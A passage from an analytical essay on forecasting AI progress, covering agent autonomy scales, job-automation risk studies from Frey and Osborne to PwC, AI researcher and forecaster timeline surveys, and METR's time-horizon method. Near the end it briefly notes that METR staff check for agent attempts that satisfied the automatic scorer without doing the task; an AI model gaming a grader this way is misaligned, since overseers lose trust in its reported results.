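| Parasuraman and colleagues | High for gathering information, analysing and acting; moderate for deciding | High for all four functions |
| Feng and colleagues | Level 1, or Level 2 if they plan the work together | Level 4 if it stops for consequential actions; Level 5 if the programmer can only watch or shut it down |

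The four-function model shows the change most clearly. In the first week, the agent was already reading the code, working out the cause and carrying out the commands. Since then, the programmer has handed over only the decision about which command to run next.

The first week is hard to grade on the user-role scale. The programmer spends the day approving things, which resembles Level 4, except that a Level 4 agent asks only about exceptional steps. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that must consult its user before every action as an example of low autonomy. But an agent that works out the whole repair and needs only a "yes" each time doesn't match Level 1 either, because at Level 1 the user does the planning.

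The grades also depend on what counts as one action. The agent chooses hundreds of commands for itself during the night, which puts it at level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale if each command counts separately. If the whole repair counts as one action, the agent is at level 5, because customers won't use the new code until the programmer approves it.

### Two dates for one level

The coding agent could have worked overnight in the first week. The programmer allowed it to do more after the weekend, though its ability hadn't improved. Forecasts can therefore refer to two different milestones: when a system can do a job alone, and when people let it. For example, agents might be able to maintain a bank's software unaided in 2028, while the bank still insisted on approving every change in 2033. A forecaster who had predicted "autonomous software maintenance by 2030" could claim to be right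 about what the agents were able to do, but would be wrong about what the bank allowed.

Users can also give an AI system autonomy before it is highly capable. For example, a developer can let a mediocre agent run unsupervised, and this may work well enough if the task is simple. The amount of autonomy users grant is therefore only indirect evidence of what AI can do.

If Feng and colleagues are right, no trend in ability can by itself give a date for Level 5. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that such agents should never be built, because more autonomy means giving up more human control. If companies followed that advice, AI systems could become capable enough for Level 5 but never reach it. Ability still matters a good deal to the forecast, because few companies would keep paying for an unsupervised agent that usually failed. The date when AI systems become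 capable enough is therefore a reasonable guess at the earliest date for *widespread* autonomy in demanding work.

The setting can shift a date just as much. Someone who forecasts "Level 4 cars" without naming the roads has to count a car that parks itself in a single car park. A car that can drive anywhere is only one level higher but may arrive decades later. AlphaGo was close to the top of the performance scale for one board game years before general systems had reached the second step. Whether full autonomy already exists also depends on the setting. *Defining AI Agents* repeats a 2025 judgement that fully autonomous AI agents are not yet in operation, but the unsupervised calculator program would have high autonomy by Feng and colleagues' definition.

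### Why single ladders survive

Critics object that a single ladder hides all these differences. It also implies that people must lose control as machines do more, which isn't always true. The overnight agent does far more unaided than the agent of the first week, but it works on a copy, so the programmer can throw away everything it has done. An agent that made one small change directly to the shop's customer records might leave the programmer with less control. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

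Lawmakers and regulators still need simple thresholds. A traffic law has to state whether the person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road, and a police officer can't enforce a rating like "high on three functions and moderate on the fourth". The US Department of Transportation adopted SAE's six levels in its policy on automated vehicles, which helped make them the de facto global standard, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024) says the levels gave engineers a common vocabulary, and notes that later versions put more emphasis on the human roles.

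This reply is convincing for the SAE levels, because the line between Levels 3 and 4 determines who must respond when something goes wrong, and the operational design domain defines where that applies. It is less convincing when the threshold is a general degree of autonomy. Feng and colleagues describe a company safety policy that treats an agent as more dangerous once it can earn money by itself. An agent that needs one click of approval to do the same would fall below that threshold, though it poses nearly the same risk.

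Details can also disappear when one organisation borrows another's levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' own AI agents by risk, adopts the five user roles and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones. But it says the Level 5 user can only monitor the agent, and leaves out the emergency off-switch. A forecast of "Level 5 agents" that uses the original definition is therefore about agents people can still shut down, while one that uses ARC's version may be about agents they can't.

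## Dating the waves from surveys of job tasks

PwC's estimate that around 30% of jobs would be at high risk of automation by the mid-2030s is based on judgements from 2013, when researchers at Oxford assessed whether machines could do 70 occupations. Later studies reused those judgements but changed the method for extending them to other workers. PwC added the timeline of three waves only in 2018.

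### Seventy occupations labelled by hand

Frey and Osborne (2013) argued in *The Future of Employment* that machines could already do almost any task given enough data about it, except where engineers faced one of three bottlenecks: perceiving and handling irregular objects in cluttered places, creative work, and social tasks such as persuasion, negotiation and care.

Their data came from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the tasks of each occupation and the abilities it requires. After they merged some categories, the data covered 702 occupations and 138 million American jobs. They and a group of machine-learning researchers read the O\*NET descriptions of 70 occupations and labelled each one 1 (automatable) or 0 (not automatable). They asked whether "state of the art computer-controlled equipment" could do the job, given plenty of data and a precise enough description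 of the tasks. An occupation received a 1 only if they thought machines could do all of its tasks, and they labelled only the occupations they were most confident about.

They then scored all 702 occupations with a classifier, a program that sorts new cases by their resemblance to labelled examples. It used nine O\*NET ratings related to the bottlenecks, including finger dexterity, originality, negotiation and how often the job involves cramped spaces. On the manual dexterity scale, screwing in a light bulb is low, packing oranges into crates as fast as possible is medium and open-heart surgery is high.

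The classifier turns the nine ratings into a single number, f, and converts it into a probability with the formula P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)). When f is 0 the probability is 50%, and when f is about 0.85 it is 70%. The effect of one rating can depend on another, so originality might matter only in jobs that also need a lot of negotiation. An occupation that resembles none of the labelled ones gets a probability close to 50%.

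To test the classifier, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the labelled occupations and had it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this a hundred times with different halves. Its average area under the curve was 0.894, which means it would correctly rank a random pair of one "automatable" and one "not automatable" occupation about 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifier therefore agreed well with the researchers' own opinions about which occupations were automatable, but they acknowledge that nobody can know whether an occupation is automatable until machines have taken it over.

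Frey and Osborne counted every job in an occupation with a probability of automation above 70% as high risk. These jobs made up 47% of US employment, while 19% were at medium risk and 33% at low risk. They said the high-risk occupations were potentially automatable over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two".

They also suggested reading the probabilities as "a rough timeline", with the most automatable occupations going first. A score of 95% means that an occupation closely resembles those the researchers labelled automatable. It doesn't measure how many years it will take until a machine can do the work. Machines may plausibly take over easier jobs earlier, but the scores don't show that an occupation at 95% will be automated before one at 75%.

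Read this way, the scores suggested two waves separated by a "technological plateau". Frey and Osborne put transport workers in the first wave, along with office and factory workers. PwC later used the same labels but expected most of the effect on transport to come in its last wave, so the labels alone don't determine the order of the waves.

### Scoring workers instead of occupations

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected to Frey and Osborne's estimates because machines usually take over tasks, not whole occupations, and people with the same job title often do different tasks. For example, Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks a 98% probability of automation, but only 24% of these clerks do their job without any group work or face-to-face contact. They gave retail salespeople 92%, but only 4% of them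 work without either.

Arntz and colleagues used PIAAC, an OECD survey in which adults report what they do at work. This created a matching problem, because PIAAC groups occupations much more broadly than O\*NET does, so each American worker in the survey matched several of the 2013 scores. Their solution had four steps:

1. Give each worker all the scores that could apply.
2. Fit an equation that predicts the score from the worker's tasks and other characteristics, such as education, income, industry and size of firm.
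3. Give more weight to the candidate scores that are closest to the prediction, and fit the equation again.
4. Repeat until the weights stop changing, then use the equation's prediction as the worker's own score.

They then applied the American equation to workers in 20 other countries. This assumes that two workers who do the same tasks face the same risk wherever they live.

Only 9% of American workers had a score of at least 70%, compared with Frey and Osborne's 47%. The average share across all 21 countries was also 9%, and national shares ranged from 6% in South Korea and Estonia to 12% in Germany and Austria. An earlier study that applied the 2013 scores directly to German occupations put 59% of German jobs at risk.

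The method known as "task-based" still relies on the 2013 occupation scores. Its equation shows how those scores vary with what workers do, and nobody made new judgments about the individual tasks.

Frey and Osborne partly anticipated the objection about contact with people, noting that cashiers, rental clerks and telemarketers deal with customers without needing much social intelligence. They also tried to allow for employers simplifying a job before automating it. Builders, for instance, can make parts of a house in a factory, where robots don't have to cope with weather and uneven ground. A salesperson's conversations with customers are therefore weak evidence that the job is safe, since the shop may be able to sell the same goods without those conversations. But these points don't justify giving every bookkeeper the same score, because some may mostly enter figures while others spend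 much of the week advising colleagues.

### An example with ten clerks

Suppose an employer has ten payroll clerks. Four only enter data, and their true probabilities of automation are 95%, 92%, 90% and 88%. The other six also settle disputes about pay, and their probabilities are 69%, 66%, 60%, 58%, 52% and 50%. The average for all ten is 72%.

| Scoring method | Scores | Clerks at 70% or more |
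|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole occupation | 72% for everyone | 10 |
| An accurate score for each clerk | 50% to 95% | 4 |
| A score for each clerk from a weak model | 50% to 65% | 0 |

The clerks and the technology are the same in all three rows. A study that scores the occupation as a whole counts all ten clerks as high risk because their average score is just above the threshold, while a study that scores each clerk accurately counts four.

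The weak model has too little information to distinguish between the clerks, so its scores stay close to the middle. In this example, it moves each clerk's score two thirds of the way towards 50%. The clerk at 95% falls to 65%, and no clerk reaches the threshold.

Scoring individual workers can also raise the share. If every clerk's true probability were seven points lower, the average would be 65% and an occupation-based study would count none of them. A study that scored individual workers would count the four clerks who were still above 70%.

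### Why PwC's share was higher

PwC's *Will robots steal our jobs?* (2017) argues that Arntz and colleagues found a low share of jobs at high risk largely because their model was weak. PwC first reproduced their results, then reran the model with different sets of information about workers and jobs. As the model's predictions improved, its scores moved away from the middle and the high-risk share rose towards the occupation-based estimate.

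PwC therefore kept the repeated reweighting only to match workers to the 2013 scores, and built a separate, more powerful classifier to estimate each worker's risk. PwC estimated that 38% of jobs in the United States were at high risk, compared with 35% in Germany, 30% in the UK and 21% in Japan.

PwC is right that a weak model gives too many people middling scores. But its test doesn't show that 38% is closer to the truth than 9%. The model's target was Frey and Osborne's 2013 scores, so the test only measures how well the model reproduces them. A perfect model would reproduce their distribution, including any mistakes. The true share could be between the two estimates or outside them.

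PwC's classifier uses facts about the worker as well as the work. British retail and British health and social care have broadly similar mixes of tasks, but PwC put 44% of jobs in retail at high risk and only 17% in health and social care. It attributes the difference mainly to education and other job requirements. It also estimated 61% for American finance and 32% for British finance, where workers are better educated on average. Education may indicate difficult work that the survey's questions miss. However, a machine that can replace a school leaver can also replace a graduate who does exactly the same tasks.

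### How PwC obtained its dates

In 2017 PwC gave only one rough date, the early 2030s, which it chose to match Frey and Osborne's "decade or two". The 2018 study extended the model to the other countries and spread the results from 2018 to 2037.

PwC did this in two stages. It first ran the model under a range of scenarios with different assumed automation rates for tasks and occupations, to see which jobs became high risk as those assumptions changed. It then let the share of high-risk jobs vary from year to year, using feedback from a computable general equilibrium model it had built to estimate AI's effect on economic output. Such models simulate how firms, households and governments respond to one another as prices and incomes change.

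The technical annex doesn't list the scenarios or give the rule that connects them to particular years, so a reader can't work out why the second wave comes in the late 2020s rather than in 2033. PwC also doesn't describe using any measure of how fast AI was improving. If robots had developed twice as fast between 2013 and 2018, the method as described would have given the same dates unless someone had changed the assumptions.

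PwC rightly warns that the results give only a broad indication and are not "precise point estimates for particular future years". Its charts are easy to misread as such estimates because they show smooth curves from 2019 to 2037.

PwC's estimate of the share of UK jobs at high risk of automation stayed the same while its date moved by several years. In March 2017 PwC estimated up to 30% by the early 2030s, and in February 2018 it estimated 30% by the mid-2030s. In July 2018, PwC (2018) described the figure as up to 30% "over the next 20 years", which would be about 2038. PwC may have been rounding, but a reader who wanted to test the forecast would need to know which date to use.

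### The results by sex, country and sector

These are PwC's estimates of the percentage of existing jobs at high risk by the end of each wave. Each figure includes the earlier waves.

| Group | Early 2020s | Late 2020s | Mid-2030s |
|---|---|---|---|
| All workers | 3 | 19 | 30 |
| Women | 4 | 23 | 26 |
| Men | 2 | 16 | 34 |
| Clerical workers | 10 | 49 | 54 |
| United States | 5 | 26 | 38 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 20 | 30 |
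| Turkey | 1 | 14 | 33 |
| Japan | 4 | 16 | 24 |
| South Korea | 2 | 12 | 22 |

The figures for all workers are medians across the 29 countries, so Cyprus counts as much as the United States. Women have a higher risk than men in the first two waves because more of them do clerical work. Men have the higher risk in the third, when PwC expected machines to replace more drivers and manual workers.

Slovakia has the highest final figure, at 44%, and Finland and South Korea have the lowest, at 22%. PwC attributes these differences partly to the size of each country's manufacturing sector and partly to how people work within each industry. It also suggests that jobs in Japan and South Korea may be at immediate risk because these countries are technologically advanced. PwC's estimates support this for Japan but not for South Korea, where the share in the first wave is below the median.

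By the mid-2030s, 52% of jobs in transport and storage are at high risk, compared with 45% in manufacturing, 21% in health and social work and 8% in education. Manufacturing would still have more high-risk jobs than transport, since it employs about 14% of workers and transport only about 5%. Finance has the highest share of jobs at high risk in the first wave, at 8%, and reaches just over 30% by the early 2030s.

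The comparisons between industries are more useful than the dates. If PwC's timeline is five years too early for every industry, transport could still be much more exposed than education. But the comparisons also depend on the labels from 2013, and a mistake in labeling one kind of work would affect the estimates for some industries more than others.

### What a larger survey can't fix

Extending the model from four countries to 29 makes averages for small groups of workers more reliable, but the evidence about what machines can do still comes from 70 judgements made around 2013.

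At the time, Frey and Osborne cited the failure of chat programs to pass for human in typed conversation as evidence that social intelligence was a bottleneck to automation. They also thought machines were unlikely to take over highly creative occupations in the next few decades. But they expected that large databases of code would eventually allow algorithms to write programs to a person's specifications. Language models have since made conversation and creative writing much easier to automate, and studies that reuse the old labels don't reflect this change.

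Frey and Osborne defend their method by saying they treated their labels as imperfect. If they labelled one occupation automatable but labelled most occupations with similar ratings not automatable, the classifier could give it a lower probability. This helps with isolated mistakes, but if they misjudged a whole kind of work, the classifier would treat the mistake as a pattern and extend it to other occupations.

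Arntz and colleagues argue that experts tend to overestimate new technology, especially for tasks that need flexibility, judgement and common sense. They say even their own 9% estimate may therefore be too high. Progress in language models is evidence that experts can also underestimate new technology, at least for work with text.

The choice of threshold makes a large difference too. According to ONS, the UK's national statistics office, McKinsey found that fewer than 5% of occupations were at risk of full automation when it used a threshold of 100%. At the 70% threshold that the other studies use, its model would put around 30% of jobs at risk. Part of this difference may come from counting occupations in the first figure and jobs in the second. In the payroll clerk example, accurate scores would put seven clerks at high risk with a threshold of 60%, four at 70% and three at 90%. There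 is no strong reason to prefer 70%, which PwC adopted to make its results comparable with the earlier studies.

None of these researchers claims that every high-risk job will disappear. Frey and Osborne considered only the jobs that existed in 2010 and did not try to forecast how many people would work in each occupation later. Arntz and colleagues add that workers can move to other tasks and that new technology creates jobs. These caveats are reasons not to read 47% as a forecast of unemployment, but they don't make the dates more reliable.

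### Asking employers for new judgements

In *Database with country-specific automation risk assessments for occupations*, Somers and Fouarge (2019) collected new judgements instead of reusing old ones. In October 2019 they surveyed 964 company owners, managers and human resources professionals in eight European countries. These respondents were expected to know about the jobs, whereas Frey and Osborne had relied on people who knew about machines.

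Respondents chose up to five occupations they knew well and saw a list of the tasks in each, usually about eight. For each task, they said whether workers would stop doing it or spend less, the same or more time on it in the next five years. They were instructed to allow for cost, law, company organisation and cultural expectations, so the question covered likely use as well as technical feasibility.

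The date is therefore part of the question. A respondent who said that clerks would stop filing paper records was making a checkable forecast for 2024. This is a clear improvement on a probability with no date. However, a five-year horizon is too short to date PwC's autonomy wave, and a respondent who thought a task would disappear in ten years had no way to say so.

The survey also has few responses about manual work. Of the 903 responses that Somers and Fouarge list by occupational group, 350 concern managers, four concern drivers and operators of mobile machinery, and four concern cleaners. None of the responses about drivers and operators came from Germany, France, Spain, Estonia or Great Britain. The employers' opinions about office work may be useful, but the data can't support separate estimates for drivers in each country.

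### Exposure to language models

Since 2023, researchers have produced new rankings based on what language models can do. These usually measure exposure, or how much AI could affect an occupation's tasks, whether by replacing workers or helping them.

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, had people and the language model GPT-4 rate tasks from O\*NET. A task counted as exposed if access to a language model, or to software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. They estimated that about 80% of American workers could have at least 10% of their tasks affected, and about 19% could have at least half affected. Higher-paid occupations were generally more exposed.

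Later ratings sometimes reverse the 2013 order. Frey and Osborne illustrated their method by explaining why a dishwasher's job was easier to automate than a public relations specialist's. Eloundou and colleagues rate public relations specialists among the most exposed occupations and dishwashers as having no exposed tasks. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023) also rank university teachers of literature and history among the occupations most exposed to language models, although PwC gave education the lowest risk of any industry.

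The two kinds of ranking conflict less than they seem to. Washing dishes has little exposure to language models, but a robot might do it. A public relations specialist who uses a language model to write press releases in half the time is highly exposed but may keep the job. Exposure includes both automation and augmentation, so it can't directly replace PwC's estimates.

Neither of these exposure studies gives dates. Eloundou and colleagues say that they don't predict when language models will develop further or when people will adopt them. To get a date from such ratings, researchers would have to rate the same tasks by the same rule every year, measure how quickly the exposed share grew, and assume that it would keep growing at that rate.

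## Asking experts and forecasters for dates

Survey researchers ask people for dates instead of working them out from job tasks. They choose the respondents, define a milestone, decide whether to ask for years or probabilities, and combine the answers into one published year. Some of these choices can move that year by decades.

### How thousands of guesses become one year

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times with almost identical questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey, which 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals answered.

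The main milestone was "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Because the machines must be unaided, the milestone requires autonomy as well as ability. Respondents had to ignore tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

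Half of the respondents, chosen at random, estimated how many years it would take for the milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. Their median answers were 5, 20 and 50 years. The other half estimated the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years, and their median answers were 10%, 30% and 50%. The wait for a 50% chance was therefore 20 years by the first group's median answers and 40 years by the second's. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they gave both equal weight.

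Each respondent supplied only three points, so forecasting every year requires fitting a curve. Grace and colleagues used the gamma distribution, a curve with two adjustable numbers, which usually can't pass through all three points. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the data and found some poor fits. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, and the fitted curve put the chance at 99.98%. But when Adamczewski used curves that matched every answer exactly, the combined result hardly changed.

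The combining matters more. Averaging the years themselves doesn't work, because a few enormous answers swamp the rest. When researchers named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do all occupations, the mean answer was about 784,000 years away. Grace and colleagues instead took the mean of everyone's probabilities for each calendar year, and published the year in which that mean reached 50%. They could also have used the median probability. Suppose five researchers give these chances for a milestone:

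| | A | B | C | D | E | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2050 | 5% | 10% | 20% | 80% | 95% | 42% | 20% |
| By 2070 | 10% | 40% | 70% | 95% | 100% | 63% | 70% |

If the chances rise evenly between the two years, the mean reaches 50% around 2058 and the median around 2062. The median starts lower and then overtakes the mean, a pattern Adamczewski found throughout the real data. People who think an event is very far off keep the mean low for centuries, and the averaged curve for all occupations doesn't reach 80% until 2843. Adamczewski uses the median but has very low confidence that it is the better method.

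### All tasks by 2047, all occupations by 2116

Grace and colleagues also asked 774 of the respondents about the "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The definition again concerns feasibility and unaided machines. These are the years in which each milestone reaches a 50% chance in the four editions:

| Survey | Respondents analysed | All tasks | All occupations |
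|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2138 date comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which places it 122 years after the survey. The latest figures appeared only in September 2026, according to Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* ("not only the tech companies' rebels are afraid", 2026).

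In every edition, researchers put the automation of all occupations more than 50 years after the date when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The two dates in each row ought to be close together, because a job consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every job too. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the dates are so far apart, but they suggest several explanations.

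The instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption appeared only in the question about tasks. People who answered the question about occupations may have allowed for wars or other disasters. That could explain some of the 69-year delay but probably not all of it, unless many researchers expect something to set science back by generations.

The order of the questions is a more plausible cause. Before estimating when all occupations would be automated, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last. They probably still had that job in mind when choosing a year for all occupations, whereas people asked about "every task" may picture a long list of typical tasks.

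When respondents named occupations they expected to be among the last to be automated, the largest group of answers was in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences. Healthcare practitioners, whose work is often physical, came third. These answers are evidence against another possible explanation, that people think of physical work when they read about jobs but not when they read about tasks.

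Respondents may also have estimated when employers would actually replace people, even though they were told to ignore adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, makes this mistake when it describes full automation of labour as requiring "economic deployment". If specialists can misread the milestone, a researcher hurrying through a survey could too. AI Impacts could test both explanations by giving one random group the occupation question without the warm-up questions and another group a stronger reminder to ignore adoption.

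Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported at least one of the two results. Six of those gave only the earlier date, the one for tasks. He recommends pooling the answers to both questions, and his pooled estimate gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Pooling stops people from picking the result they prefer, but 2073 is a compromise between two inconsistent answers. He would rather people quoted the 20% and 80% dates than the 50% date.

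Even that range leaves out most of the disagreement. The middle half of Adamczewski's pooled forecasts for 2048 runs from 1% to 60%. Researchers seem largely unaware of how much they differ. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date for all tasks, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

### An 80% chance, and 2050 if it happens

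The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same panel, which includes AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers the panel gave about artificial general intelligence (AGI) between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

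The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that does better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. Running it may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. (A footnote on the same page refers instead to "top human performance", which is a stricter standard.)

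Panelists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and the year this would happen if it did. They didn't directly estimate when the system would exist. The median expert gave an 80% chance and a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The year 2050 is a conditional forecast. It leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree on AGI this century. Multiplying the two answers gives the overall chance by 2050:

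0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

The same calculation gives an overall chance of 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.50 / 0.80). That is halfway between the 50% and 75% points, so the overall median is around 2057 if the chance rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. A headline saying that experts expect AGI by 2050 therefore overstates their confidence.

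This arithmetic is only approximate, because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of separate sets of answers. An imaginary panel of three shows how far off it could be:

| Panelist | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| C | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 20% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but the median of the panelists' individual overall probabilities is 20%. To get the right figure, the institute would have to multiply each panelist's answers together before taking the median.

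A question about a future vote can be resolved clearly by counting the votes, but panelists then have to predict their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, readers thank the institute for correcting a result from the panel's first report, which had presented a forecast of panelists' votes as an ordinary probability. Expecting 30% of the panel to call progress rapid is different from giving a 30% chance that it will be rapid, since nearly everyone would vote the same way if the evidence turned out to be obvious.

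The panel's conditional median is 2050, eight years later than the AI Impacts date of 2042, and its unconditional median is later still. The panel's date ought to be earlier, because its milestone is easier than the AI Impacts one in most respects. It excludes physical work, allows a few failures and permits much higher costs. Machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people would easily meet it once they were on sale. The need for a majority vote could explain a few years of the gap. The rest probably comes from who answered and how each group combined the answers.

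### Metaculus and its two kinds of general AI

On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, volunteers give probabilities for a range of dates and can update their forecasts at any time. Two of its best-known questions are *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). Both require a single system that passes several tests, so a collection of separate programs wouldn't count.

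The tests for weakly general AI include passing for human in a typed conversation, doing school mathematics and learning an old Atari game. The tests for general AI are harder. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, starts with a two-hour conversation that may include images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine. The system must also be able to assemble a model car when given a suitable robot body, so the milestone includes some of the physical work that the Forecasting Research Institute leaves out.

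| Date of the forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| July and August 2025 | May 2027 | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | – | June 2033 |
| Early 2026 | April 2028 | September 2032 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The early 2026 figures come from Longterm Wiki's copies of the pages, and the July 2026 figures come from Metaculus's own list of questions. Over roughly a year, the median date for general AI moved three months later. The median for weakly general AI moved almost 16 months later, so in July 2026 the median forecast put it further away than it had a year earlier.

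The passing of time alone could account for this whole delay, even if forecasters were no less impressed with AI than before. In July 2025 they gave weakly general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 28 December 2025. It didn't arrive by then, so that part of the forecast dropped out. If they had changed nothing else, the new median would have been the old 62.5% point, which lies between May 2027 and May 2030 and would be around November 2028 if the chance rose evenly. The median forecast made in July 2026 was slightly earlier than that.

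The forecast dates may also be later than the dates when AI systems gain the relevant abilities, because the criteria require a system to be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". An AI company has little commercial reason to arrange a two-hour conversation with hostile judges or to teach its best model an old video game, so a capable system might exist for some time before anyone showed that it passed.

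### Who answers

A survey can also go wrong by asking the wrong people. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) criticises an earlier survey by Müller and Bostrom, in which only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts. The largest group was 72 participants in an AGI conference, who were also the most willing to respond. People who build a career on general intelligence are likely to think it is achievable, so their answers don't represent the whole field.

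AI Impacts tries to avoid this by inviting everyone it can reach who has published in its chosen venues, and by paying them to respond. According to its *FAQ*, the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. But only 15% of the people it contacted took part, and that fell to 10% in December 2024, when 2,052 people responded to 19,874 invitations. After AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained.

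The known gaps in the sample mostly suggest that its dates are too late. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond in 2023, but those who did expected machines to master all tasks 11 years earlier than other respondents did. Portfolio.hu reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because these companies now publish less in the venues where AI Impacts finds names.

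Staff at one of those companies expect faster progress than the public does. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of staff at Anthropic, but 39% of US adults, expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff think AI will be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. Part of that second difference may reflect the jobs people do, since a programmer's work may be easier to automate than a nurse's. Anthropic's staff may also know more about coming systems, but people who expected little from AI would be less likely to work there.

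A newer survey of researchers gives much earlier dates, but it was small and set a lower bar for AGI. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* ("researchers warn about AI's greatest risk") reports that the publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. It found that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. The median answer was therefore roughly 2029 to 2031. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is far less than doing every task or every profession. More than half of the researchers said that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough.

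### Old answers and shared mistakes

The 2042 date from AI Impacts appeared in September 2026, about 21 months after the researchers were surveyed in December 2024. A delay that long can matter, because the date for all tasks moved by 13 years in the 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, though it had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. The 2042 date is therefore best read as what the researchers thought in December 2024, since their views may have changed by the time it appeared. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys its panel every month, so its forecasts are less out of date.

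The objection that AI researchers aren't expert forecasters is harder to answer. Grace and colleagues accept it, and point out that specialists in other fields have often forecast badly. They also treat the effects of question wording in their own survey as evidence against the accuracy of the results. If a small change in a question moves the answer by decades, the respondents can't have had a firm date in mind.

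Superforecasters have good forecasting records, so their dates are a partial check on the experts'. Their median date for AGI is only three years earlier, which suggests that the experts' lack of forecasting practice doesn't greatly change their dates. Both groups could still be wrong, because a good record on questions that resolve within a year or two may not carry over to forecasts about 2050. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, which would remain even if they all agreed.

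The main argument for surveying so many people is that their mistakes partly cancel out. If some researchers are too optimistic and others too pessimistic, the average can be more accurate than most of their individual forecasts. Groups of forecasters have done reasonably well over short periods. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says the combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks but too low on revenue.

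But averaging removes only the mistakes that people don't share. The gap between tasks and occupations has persisted through all four AI Impacts surveys, even though the number of respondents rose from 352 to a peak of 2,778. A larger sample measures average opinion more precisely, but it doesn't necessarily make the predicted date more accurate.

AI Impacts replies that governments and companies have to act on some guess about the future, and that the combined guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. This is a good reason to run the surveys, but not to rely on a particular year. The changes between editions are more trustworthy than the years themselves. If the wording of a question makes everyone's answer 20 years too late, it does so in every edition, so comparing editions largely removes the error. The move from 2061 to 2042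 is therefore fairly strong evidence that researchers came to expect machines to master all tasks sooner, even if both dates are wrong.

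## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI completes alone

METR measures how long a task an AI system can complete without help, and forecasters extend the trend in those measurements to estimate dates. This method has an advantage over surveys of opinion because it starts from test results. But forecasters still have to assume that the trend will continue and that the test tasks resemble the work they are making forecasts about.

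### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a human time of two hours.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times. Staff look for attempts that satisfied the automatic scorer without really doing the task.
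3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.
5. METR plots the horizons of successive models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as:

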